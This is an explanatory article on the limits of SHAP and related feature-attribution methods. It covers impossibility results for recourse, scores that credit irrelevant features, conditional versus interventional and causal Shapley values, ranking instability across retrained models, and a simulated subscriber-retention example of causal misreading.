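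*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) directly tests models that predict whether bladder cancer will return. For some features, doctors know which direction is worse. The test changes each of these to the next-worse value found among the patients, for example from tumour stage Ta to T1, and keeps the rest of the record the same. If the predicted risk falls, the model has the direction wrong for that patient. The researchers ran the test on all 50 cross-validation splits to separate errors that appeared once from those that recurred every time. They reported SHAP separately because its scores may identify the features behind a prediction without reliably giving the direction of their effect.

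A direct test covers only the changes that the user tries, and a record with one altered entry may describe a patient who could not exist. But the test measures the behaviour the user is asking about, and the user can see exactly which changes it covered.

### Recourse and robustness

This matters for applicants who want to reverse a credit model's decision. In experiments from 2024, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* checked whether the features that SHAP and LIME highlighted were responsive, meaning that an applicant could get the outcome they wanted by changing that feature alone. In one case SHAP highlighted credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, in 32.3% of its explanations, but the feature was responsive in only 10.7%. Even when a highlighted feature was responsive, the explanation did not always indicate whether to raise or lower it.

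In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that, in general, no single attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point to a change that achieves the user's aim whenever a limited change can do so. It is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores.

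Suppose a model approves loans of up to two years and loans of at least four years, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the length by at most 1.2 years. Someone who asks for 2.5 years can get approval only by shortening the loan, so a recourse-sensitive method must give the length a negative score. Someone who asks for 3.5 years can get approval only by lengthening the loan, so the score must be positive.

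A robust score cannot jump from negative to positive, so it must pass through zero somewhere between 2.8 and 3.2 years. Everyone in that range could get approval by moving in either direction, but an applicant whose score is zero gets no advice. To avoid this, the score would have to jump, and two nearly identical applicants would then receive opposite recommendations.

This theorem covers more methods than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues because it does not require completeness or linearity. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The result also applies to counterfactual explanations, which show the user an altered input that would receive a different decision. But it proves only that every method must fail somewhere, and does not limit how well a method does elsewhere. If a model approves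 every income above a single threshold, for example, there is no gap and no conflict.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting the method return several attributions at once. It could then recommend both shortening and lengthening a three-year loan. They also identify classes of continuous functions for which recourse sensitivity is achievable. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves another impossibility theorem, this time for counterfactual explanations. No single method can meet every requirement on a list that includes such natural ones as always returning an explanation and giving the same explanations to cases with the same decision. Each compatible selection from the list leads to a different type of counterfactual.

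### High scores for features that cannot matter

Another criticism is that SHAP can give a high score to a feature that has no bearing on the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva review the evidence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), including an example that two of them first published in 2024. An imaginary college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model uses three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether they come from an urban household, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for humanities and science students.

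The model predicts 1 for an urban honours student who studies science. Changing the student's subject or household cannot alter that prediction, but removing honours status can. With all twelve combinations of features equally likely, the SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for household and −0.5 for subject. SHAP therefore gives no importance to the one feature that determines this prediction, and its largest score in magnitude goes to subject, which has no effect on it.

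The zero comes from averaging over orders. Learning that the student has honours lowers the expected number of activities if nothing else is known, because some students without honours get 4 or 7. It raises the expected number if the subject is already known to be science, because science students without honours get 0. The four possible contributions, each multiplied by its weight, cancel exactly:

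⅓ × (−5/12) + ⅙ × (−2/3) + ⅙ × ½ + ⅓ × ½ = 0

A user who ran the shortcut test on these scores for a single student would wrongly rule out honours status as a shortcut and wrongly suspect that the subject is one.

Létoffé and colleagues call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the honours student, the only such set is honours status alone, so household and subject are irrelevant.

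SHAP gives the subject a negative score because learning that it is science lowers the expected number of activities for someone who does not yet know the student's honours status. A defender of SHAP could again reply, correctly, that the score reflects this change in expectation and not the effect of changing the subject. But few people who see "subject: −0.5" beside a prediction would guess that changing the subject has no effect on it.

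The failures also occur with ordinary categories. The same researchers had earlier examined every possible yes/no function of four on/off features. In more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant feature received a non-zero score for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature received the highest score. Many of the misplaced scores may therefore have been small, which makes the first figure less alarming. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the counterexamples to continuous models with a limit on how fast the output can change. In one of these models, the feature that determines the prediction scores 0 and the irrelevant feature scores ½.

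Their proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S), which was originally the expected output when only the features in S are known. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Honours status then scores 1, and household and subject score 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The group's *The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced nuSHAP, a tool that estimates these scores, and compared its rankings with those of the standard SHAP software. The tests covered eleven combinations of classifier and dataset, with 50 predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for the MNIST digits. For large models, nuSHAP checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so a "guarantee" means that the sample contained no counterexample. The average agreement between the two tools' top features, where 1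 is perfect, was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for one of adult incomes and 0 for MNIST.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. Low agreement also shows only that the two definitions rank features differently. To show that the new ranking is more useful, researchers would have to give each ranking to different people doing the same task and see who does better.

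An applicant seeking recourse needs to know which way to change a feature, and the corrected scores would not show this. Fixing one more feature can never remove a guarantee, so every corrected score is zero or positive. The applicant could learn from the scores that income matters to the refusal, but would still have to run the model to find out whether to earn more or less.

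## One prediction from two correlated inputs

Conditional and interventional SHAP differ in how they fill in unknown features. When features are correlated, this difference can change which feature gets credit, and a model with two inputs is enough to show it.

Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, with both values equally common, and they are always equal to each other. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example. For instance, x₁ could record whether a pump is running, and the model could predict whether water is flowing. The feature x₂ could record either the switch that starts the pump or a lamp that lights up while the pump runs. The data would look the same in both cases.

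### The values, step by step

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is ½, so the two scores must add up to the difference, ½. The expected output is ½ when neither input is known, 1 when only x₁ = 1 is known, and 1 when both are known. The versions of SHAP differ only in the value they give v({2}), the expected output when x₂ = 1 is known and x₁ is not.

The interventional version sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from its usual distribution regardless. Half of the draws are 1, so v({2}) = ½. The conditional version draws x₁ only from cases in which x₂ is 1. In all of those x₁ is 1 too, so v({2}) = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the scores:

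| Version | v({2}) | If x₁ comes first | If x₂ comes first | Scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ | x₁ adds ½, x₂ adds 0 | x₂ adds 0, x₁ adds ½ | (½, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | x₁ adds ½, x₂ adds 0 | x₂ adds ½, x₁ adds 0 | (¼, ¼) |

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a further version, in which v({2}) is the expected output if someone set x₂ to 1 in the real world. If x₂ is the switch, turning it on starts the pump, so x₁ becomes 1, v({2}) = 1 and the scores are (¼, ¼). If x₂ is the lamp, lighting it by hand doesn't affect the pump, so v({2}) = ½ and the scores are (½, 0). The two cases have the same function, data and prediction, and differ only in the assumed direction of cause and effect.

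The feature x₂ gets a conditional score of ¼ even though the model never uses it. Janzing and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets a score of zero. The rule concerns contributions to v, and x₂ contributes to the conditional v because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. A non-zero conditional score therefore does not prove that the model depends on the feature.

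### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. They approximated it with the interventional expectation, which is easier to compute, by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectation is itself the right quantity, and they wrote partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional one.

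Their argument separates a real feature, such as the state of the pump, from the number that someone feeds into the model. Normally the number copies the feature, but a person can type in anything. The inputs cause the output in the plain sense that the program computes one from the other. That is the only causal knowledge the interventional version needs:

E[output | do(inputs in S = their values)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

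Here "do" is the standard notation for an intervention, x_S stands for the inputs that the user sets, and X_rest stands for the other inputs, which are drawn from their usual joint distribution. The other inputs stay correlated with one another but not with the inputs in S.

The alternative is to be true to the data, a phrase from the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020). The case for this is clearest when one feature stands in for another. Suppose a lender's model reads only the applicant's neighbourhood, x₁, and neighbourhood coincides exactly with ethnic group, x₂. The model then treats the two groups differently in every case. The interventional score for ethnic group is 0, which is correct because the model doesn't read that feature, but it could badly mislead an auditor. The conditional score is ¼. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature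 importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) connects the conditional version with an information-theoretic view of influence, in which a feature matters if it helps to predict the features that the model uses.

For the same reason, conditional scores can't show which input a model uses. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output in every case that occurs, so all three get the conditional scores (¼, ¼). Their interventional scores are (½, 0), (0, ½) and (¼, ¼), respectively. An engineer needs to know which of the three is running before disconnecting the sensor that supplies x₂.

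Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. An exact conditional calculation requires up to 2^d different distributions, so in practice explaining a model requires building a second model of how the features relate. The scores also depend on which features the user lists. For example, if a model multiplies two independent on/off features, A and B, each on half the time, then each scores 3/8 when both are on. If a third input, C, is added that always equals B, then under Kumar and colleagues' formulas A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. A now scores two and a half times as much as B, although no prediction has changed. If B were a protected characteristic, two auditors of the same model could report different scores for it because only one had listed C.

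One version of SHAP for decision trees estimates conditional expectations from the training examples that reach each branch. Kumar and colleagues note that the trees hold no information about features they never use, so the method is not designed to give those features a score. An auditor who chose it to catch the lender's proxy might still get a score of zero.

Interventional scores have the opposite weakness, because they require the model's output on inputs that never occur. Calculating v({1}) for the pump involves the input (1, 0), in which the pump runs while the switch is off. This does no harm when f = x₁. But the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ also equals x₁ in every real case, so it would pass any test on real data, yet it returns 11 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1). Its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 5½ and −5. These scores describe the function accurately, and they would matter if a sensor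 failed and the two inputs no longer matched. But they are a peculiar account of an ordinary prediction, since training did not constrain the model's output on impossible inputs.

Such inputs arise easily. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with two independent features and a third that an analyst made by multiplying them. Almost any intervention on the first two makes the product wrong. They also cite work from 2020 that exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial records that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

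Neither side of this argument has refuted the other. Janzing and colleagues are right that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for an unused input. That guarantee is useful for questions about the program itself, but much less useful for finding out whom its decisions affect. For that, an auditor would learn more from directly comparing the decisions for the two groups than from either score.

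### Adding a causal graph

Heskes and colleagues object to separating real features from model inputs. If x₂ is the pump's switch, flipping it changes x₁ and therefore the prediction, and people who ask for an explanation often want to hear about such root causes. Interventional scores miss them because they include only direct effects. A causal Shapley value also includes indirect effects and can report the two parts separately. In the switch case, the ¼ for x₁ is entirely direct and the ¼ for x₂ is entirely indirect. This breakdown shows that the model never uses x₂ directly, which can't be seen from the scores alone.

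They worked through four ways in which two correlated features might be related, all of which produce the same distribution of data. The table applies their reasoning to the pump. The table's last column shows a variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the switch case, only one order qualifies, and it gives all the credit to an input that the model ignores.

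| Assumed relation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ (lamp) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ (switch) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) |
| A common cause sets both | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Each affects the other | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

In a 2020 experiment, Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, which had similar temperatures (about 13 °C) and similar predictions (6,117 and 6,241 rentals). The interventional scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal scores, computed on the assumption that season affects weather, also attributed part of each prediction to season. They differed between the two days because 13 °C is cool for October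 and warm for December. The researchers found the causal explanations more natural and cited psychological research on how people judge causes. They did not test the explanations on users, and said that such studies were still needed.

Newer methods assign credit to the arrows of the graph instead of its features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which changes what one feature passes along a single arrow and leaves the other arrows alone. In the paper's example, x₂ is the sum of x₁ and a part of its own. A causal Shapley value sometimes sets x₂ to its observed value while x₁ is still unknown, although x₂ may have reached that value only because of x₁. Restricting the orders so that a cause always comes before its effects avoids this, but the cause then never gets credit for what they contribute together.

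DAG-SHAP is meant to credit each feature only for the part of it that no other feature determines, and to make the scores add up. These two requirements are enough to determine the scores in the pump example. If x₁ is the lamp, it only copies the switch and has no part of its own, so it gets 0 and the switch gets ½. If x₂ is the lamp, the scores are (½, 0).

All these methods assume the graph is correct, and the data may not reveal a mistake in it, because the same data fit every row of the table. Mistaking the lamp for a switch moves half of x₁'s score to x₂ under causal Shapley values, and all of it under the requirements for DAG-SHAP. Heskes and colleagues show that even an arrow with no strength can change the scores. In their example, a network returns 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is on. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the analyst assumes that x₁ precedes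 x₂, the causes-first scores become 0 and ½, though the data and the network are unchanged. The scores that average over all orders do not change. The researchers therefore see a case for the causes-first version only when there is a clear order in time.

An analyst can compute causal Shapley values without the complete graph, using only a rough ordering of groups of features and, for each group, whether its members share a common cause or affect one another. But the last two rows of the table differ only in whether the features share a common cause or affect one another, and this changes the scores from (½, 0) to (¼, ¼).

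### When retraining changes the ranking

The discussion so far has taken the model as fixed. Training on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal could just as well have produced f = x₂, which is equally accurate and has the opposite interventional scores. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers, turns this observation into a theorem. It is about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, for example by the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. The preprint defines three properties that one might want from such a ranking:

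- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP and IG.)

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features, training can produce two models that score them in opposite orders. To prove this, suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

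The argument depends on such pairs of models existing, which the preprint derives from symmetry. The two features must be correlated and interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, and the training procedure must be random and not built to favor either one. This result is narrower than the preprint's headline claim about collinear (strongly correlated) features in general. In the preprint's own results on 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each mattered clearly more than the other.

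The preprint also estimates how lopsided a single model's scores can be. It considers gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the ones before. If two features have correlation ρ, the one that the first tree happens to choose absorbs most of the signal they share, and later trees find little use for the other. In an idealised version, the ratio of their importance is

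1/(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so out of 100 uses the favoured feature would get 84 and the other 16. At ρ = 0.99 it is 1/0.0199, or about 50, and the split would be 98 to 2. The features are almost the same, yet a reader of the scores would conclude that one hardly matters.

Real models are less extreme. In the preprint's simulations at ρ = 0.9, the average ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. For the shallowest trees, a corrected formula, 1/(1 − 0.6ρ²), fits the measurements better. Unlike the original formula, it never exceeds 2.5, however close ρ comes to 1. The theory also predicts that the imbalance is unlimited for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, and that it disappears in large random forests, whose trees are trained independently. Proof-checking software has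 verified 305 theorems and lemmas for the preprint, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms but not that the axioms describe how boosting behaves.

The evidence that rankings change is stronger than the evidence for the ratio. The researchers trained 50 boosted models on a standard breast-cancer dataset, where two measurements of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of these two measurements flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Testing every model on the same patients reduced the number of unstable feature pairs across the dataset from 162 to 102, out of 435, so some of the instability came from differences in the test set. The researchers also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of these, at least one correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset needs only one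 such pair to count, so this does not mean that most rankings on most datasets are arbitrary.

If a ranking can't have all three properties, the user has to give one up. A user who keeps a single model's ranking gives up stability, and the preprint recommends at least disclosing this. Its preferred alternative is to train many models, average their importance scores and report a tie when features can't be separated. A lender would then tell the applicant that income and debt were jointly the main reasons for refusal. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for one pair of features in a German credit dataset from 40% to 0%.

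For the two tumour measurements, averaging 25 models still left a flip rate of 30%. The preprint reports a rate of 0 with 50 models, but that figure is suspect because the researchers had trained only 50. Unless they drew with repeats, every average used the same models. By their formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

The more basic difficulty is that an average describes the training procedure, while the applicant's refusal came from one particular model. Suppose half of the retrained pump models read only x₁ and half read only x₂. The average of their interventional scores is (¼, ¼), which is also the conditional answer for each model. This is a fair summary of what one can learn from such data, but it is wrong about every model, because disconnecting the sensor a model doesn't read would leave its output unchanged.

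*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that switching to conditional SHAP does not help when two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. Exact duplicates are an exception, since their conditional scores are always tied. The preprint's experiments are hard to interpret because they used the interventional setting of the standard SHAP software as a stand-in for conditional SHAP, which the preprint concedes is not a definitive test. Two of its tables are also inconsistent about how different the effects must be for the ranking to become stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and 0 in the other.

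### The causal claim that an interventional score supports

For the pump model at (1, 1), the score of ½ for x₁ supports the statement that setting the model's first input to 1, while its second input varies as usual, raises the expected output from ½ to 1. With more features, the score is a weighted average of such changes over all the sets of other inputs that someone might already have fixed. This is a causal statement about the program's output, because it describes how that output changes when someone sets an input.

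An input that the function ignores always gets an exact interventional score of zero, so if the exact score is non-zero, the output must depend on that input for some records, though possibly only ones that could never occur. An input that the function uses can also score zero, as happened with the honours student, whose honours status determined the prediction.

The score compares the prediction with an average rather than with the output at the opposite setting, so it does not give the effect of changing the input from its present value. Switching x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the pump model's output by 1, which is twice the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for curved functions, the score can even have the wrong sign.

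The score of 0 for x₂ also doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a change in the real feature that x₂ records. If x₂ records the switch, turning it off stops the pump, x₁ becomes 0 and the prediction drops from 1 to 0. If x₂ records the lamp, removing the bulb leaves the prediction at 1 as long as x₁ is still 1. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the pump is wired. Even a correct wiring diagram for the inputs would only predict the model's output, not whether the water flows.

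## A subscriber-retention model read for business advice

Managers who look at a SHAP plot usually want to change something outside the model. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues imagine a company whose managers use a model that predicts which subscribers will renew to decide how to keep more of them. The article is part of the SHAP documentation, and its co-author Scott Lundberg developed SHAP with Lee. The researchers simulated the customers, so they could compare each feature's SHAP plot with the true effect of changing that feature.

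### How the simulated customers decide

The data describe 10,000 customers. A gradient-boosted model, built with the XGBoost software, sees eight features of each one: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the company, and the state of the regional economy. It does not see how much the customer needs the product, or how many bugs the customer ran into. The simulation's code sets the log-odds of renewal, the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of leaving. With its constants multiplied out, the rule is:

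log-odds = 1.26 · need + 0.56 · usage + 0.70 · economy + 0.35 · discount + 0.105 · interactions + 0.035 · sales calls − 0.0175 · bugs met + 0.7/(u/4 + 0.25) + constant + noise

Here u is the time since the last upgrade, from 0 to 20. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. Ad spend is missing from the formula because it has no effect.

The features also affect one another. Each sales call produces an interaction and raises need by 0.1. Customers with high need use the product more and report more of the bugs they encounter. Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers with low need. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers who upgraded recently.

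SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features. The table compares the effect directions shown in the SHAP plots with the true effects.

| Feature | SHAP plot: as the feature rises, predicted renewal | True effect of raising it | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | rises | rises | none |
| Sales calls | rises too little | rises | interactions take some of the credit |
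| Ad spend | rises | none | usage and recent upgrades, both measured |
| Discount | falls | rises slightly | need, unmeasured |
| Bugs reported | rises | none | mainly need, unmeasured |

A manager who acted on the top three features would cut discounts, buy more advertising and ask the engineers for more bugs. None of this would raise renewals, and the smaller discounts would lower them slightly. Only the request for more bugs is obviously a bad idea. The model may still predict renewals well. A finance team can forecast revenue using the fact that people who report bugs tend to renew, as long as customers and staff keep behaving as they did before.

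### Features without a confounder

The plot for the economy matches the true effect because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else that influences renewal. Dillon and colleagues point out that an analyst can partly check for this independence by testing whether a feature overlaps with the other measured ones. Ruling out hidden common causes takes knowledge of the business. Features this independent are rare outside experiments, and the company in this example can't change the economy anyway.

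Sales calls have no confounder either, since the simulation assigns them at random, but the plot understates their effect. One more call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through the extra interaction and about 0.126 by increasing need, roughly 0.27 in all. A model that also includes interactions can attribute much of this effect to them. Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, and the new plot came closer to the true effect. A manager deciding whether to make more calls wants the total effect, so the model should exclude features that calls affect.

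### Ad spend and double machine learning

Ad spend doesn't affect renewal, but it summarises two features that do. The code generates it by multiplying monthly usage by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, then adding 1 or 2 if the last upgrade was recent. XGBoost favours simple models, so a single column that carries the information of two is useful. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, showed that removing a variable with a high Shapley value doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, and that removing one with a low value can. Removing ad spend might not make them worse either, because usage and the time since the last upgrade already contain all its information about renewal.

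Both of these confounders are in the data, so Dillon and colleagues could adjust for them with double machine learning. This method estimates the average effect of one feature, T, on an outcome, Y, given a set of possible confounders, W. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the confounders, and subtract the prediction from each customer's actual ad spend. Call the remainder T̃.
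2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract again. Call this remainder Ỹ.
3. Fit a line that predicts Ỹ from T̃. In the simplest version its slope is Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃², summed over customers.

Suppose two customers both have a usage of 0.5 and no recent upgrade, and the company spent 0.46 on advertising to one and 0.49 on the other. A good model in the first step predicts about 0.47 for both. The remainder, actual spending minus predicted spending, is the random factor. It is unrelated to usage, upgrades or need, so the method treats it as a small accidental experiment. If advertising worked, customers with a positive remainder would renew more often than the second model predicts.

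Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The P-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. This result agrees with the simulation, but a high P-value is only weak evidence that the effect is zero. If the first step worked perfectly, the remainders would all lie between -0.045 and 0.045, while ad spend runs from near 0 to almost 3. With so little variation left, even 10,000 customers might not be enough to detect a moderate effect.

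Choosing W requires some causal knowledge, because W must not include effects of the feature under study. If the analysts had controlled for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls, for example, their estimate would have left out the part of the effect that works through interactions.

### Discounts and bug reports

Double machine learning estimated a large negative effect for discounts, although the true effect is positive. The estimate is wrong because the method cannot adjust for customers' need for the product, which nobody measured.

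In the code, a customer whose need is 1 gets an average discount of about 19%, and one whose need is −1 gets about 31%. The extra discount raises the second customer's log-odds of renewing by 0.04, but the lower need reduces them by 2.52, about sixty times as much. In the data, customers with bigger discounts leave more often because they tend to have lower need.

Controlling for the other seven features does not fix this. Usage, for example, is only a weak guide to need, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the quantity from which the code calculates usage. After the first step, T̃ still contains a part of the discount that the sales staff chose because of need. In a linear model in which discount has the true effect θ and need has the effect β, the slope in the third step approaches

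θ + β · Cov(T̃, need) / Var(T̃)

β is large, and the covariance is negative because customers with more need get smaller discounts. More data would bring the estimate closer to this wrong value.

Bug reports have the same problem. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. But the customers who report the most bugs tend to be the ones who need the product most, so a model that predicts well will associate more reports with a higher chance of renewal.

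Measuring need, or something close to it, would help. If the company can't do that, it has to find or create variation in discounts that is unrelated to need, most reliably by assigning discounts at random. Dillon and colleagues also describe methods that use partial randomness. A company that can't assign a treatment could email a random group of customers to encourage them to take it up. It could also compare regions where a change arrived at different times, or customers just above and just below a cut-off, such as $5,000 in monthly revenue.

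### When a plot does have a causal reading

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output as an analyst sets one feature to a series of values. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula is the same as one that statisticians use to calculate causal effects. For a model g, a chosen feature X_S and the other features X_C, the plot shows

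PD(x) = E[ g(x, X_C) ]

with X_C drawn from its usual distribution. The back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl published in 1993, gives the average outcome in the world after someone sets X_S to x:

E[ Y | do(X_S = x) ] = E[ E(Y | X_S = x, X_C) ]

The outer average is again over the usual distribution of X_C. If g(x, X_C) equals the true average outcome for each combination of features, the two right-hand sides are identical. Interventional SHAP also uses the plotted quantity as v(S) when S contains only this feature. In a model without interactions, a scatter plot of interventional SHAP scores is the partial dependence plot moved up or down, so the same conditions apply to it.

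Pearl's formula is valid when X_C meets the back-door criterion. This means that X_C contains no effects of X_S and blocks every path between X_S and Y that begins with an arrow into X_S. Each such path roughly represents a common cause.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading. The model must predict well, so that g is close to the real process, and the analyst must know enough about the causal structure to make sure that the back-door criterion holds. These two requirements determine whether the reading is true. The third is a practical need for a suitable tool to display the model, such as a partial dependence plot.

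Discounts and bug reports fail the criterion because X_C doesn't include need. Sales calls fail it because X_C includes interactions, which are an effect of calls. Ad spend passes, so its plot must be misleading because of the model. A model equal to the true average renewal rate would not depend on ad spend given usage and the time since the last upgrade, but the fitted model uses ad spend as a substitute for them. Ordinary accuracy tests may not expose this, since high ad spend always comes with a recent upgrade in the data. A partial dependence plot also averages over combinations of high ad spend and an old upgrade, which no customer has.

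The criterion also qualifies some advice in the SHAP article, where Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to control for a feature is generally safer doing so. Zhao and Hastie's diagrams include an exception called a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Suppose a company sends a representative to customers who are heavy users or live in a booming region. Among the customers visited, the light users must all live in booming regions, so usage and the economy are linked even though neither affects the other. Controlling for visits can therefore create a false effect.

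In their own examples, Zhao and Hastie had to rely on judgement for the causal knowledge. They trained three kinds of model on housing data from 506 areas around Boston, first published in 1978, to study how air pollution affects prices. In the plots, prices seemed to hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then to drop. To read this causally, they had to assume that pollution does not affect any other feature in the data and that those features block every back-door path. They left open whether the drop was real or the result of leftover confounding.

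The same data show why the analyst must also choose between a total effect and a direct one. In the raw data, houses further from the city's employment centres cost more. When Zhao and Hastie varied the distance in the model and held the other features fixed, predicted prices fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Both patterns could be causal. A central location may raise crime, which lowers prices, while buyers still pay more for a short commute when all else is equal.

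### How often researchers make this mistake

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mainly in business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the data and not just about the model. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies a rate of more than half among the rest. Some of the reviewed papers use SHAP scores to identify which smartphone features customers prefer or what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and one recommends machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

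The count includes claims of different strength. Some of the claims Wang and colleagues object to are only that people with larger SHAP values for a feature are more likely to have the outcome. That can be true of a good model, just as customers who report bugs really are more likely to renew. Advice to change the feature needs much more support than a claim of this kind.

Sarpong and Commey list three causal misreadings that they say have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and that one feature matters more than another to the underlying phenomenon. They are too strict in requiring causal assumptions for the first two, which concern only the model's output. Anyone who can run the model can test those, and the pump model is already a counterexample to the second. The managers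 made the third mistake, which running the model cannot correct.

### Tests against a known process

Wang and colleagues also tested how well explanations recover a known process. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, one for each combination of three levels of four factors: the number of features, the correlation between them, the nonlinear terms and the interactions. For each dataset they tried several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and explained the best one with SHAP and LIME.

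One of their measures, direction alignment, measures whether an explanation moves the right way when a feature changes. For SHAP, the researchers shifted one feature, recalculated its score and checked whether the score and the true outcome had moved in the same direction. Two scores give more information than one. Function B rises and then falls, but its score of 1 at the input 1 doesn't show the fall. Its score at 0.9 is 1.2, so comparing the two scores does show it. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the fitted model and their importance in the true process.

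The explanations were often right on average, but the results varied widely. They were reliable only when the model predicted well, and even then some were badly wrong. Correlation between features reduced their reliability the most, while nonlinear terms and interactions made little practical difference.

The design favoured the explanations in two ways. The outcome depended only on features available to the model, plus noise, so the simulations left out the problem that ruined the estimate for discounts. The researchers also defined a feature's true importance for SHAP by applying SHAP to the true process, so a ranking could score perfectly while repeating a fault of SHAP itself, such as the zero for the honours student. Rank correlation also barely penalizes an error about which feature a manager would act on first. With ten features, swapping the top two still gives a correlation of 0.99.

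*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares ordinary SHAP with causal Shapley values on salaries simulated from three inputs with a known causal structure. Conditional SHAP gave the same v(S) as the causal version for only four of the eight possible sets of known inputs. The paper concludes that both interventional and conditional SHAP misrepresent the process that produced the data. This is a single constructed example that treats the causal values as correct, but it shows that ordinary SHAP can go wrong with as few as three inputs.

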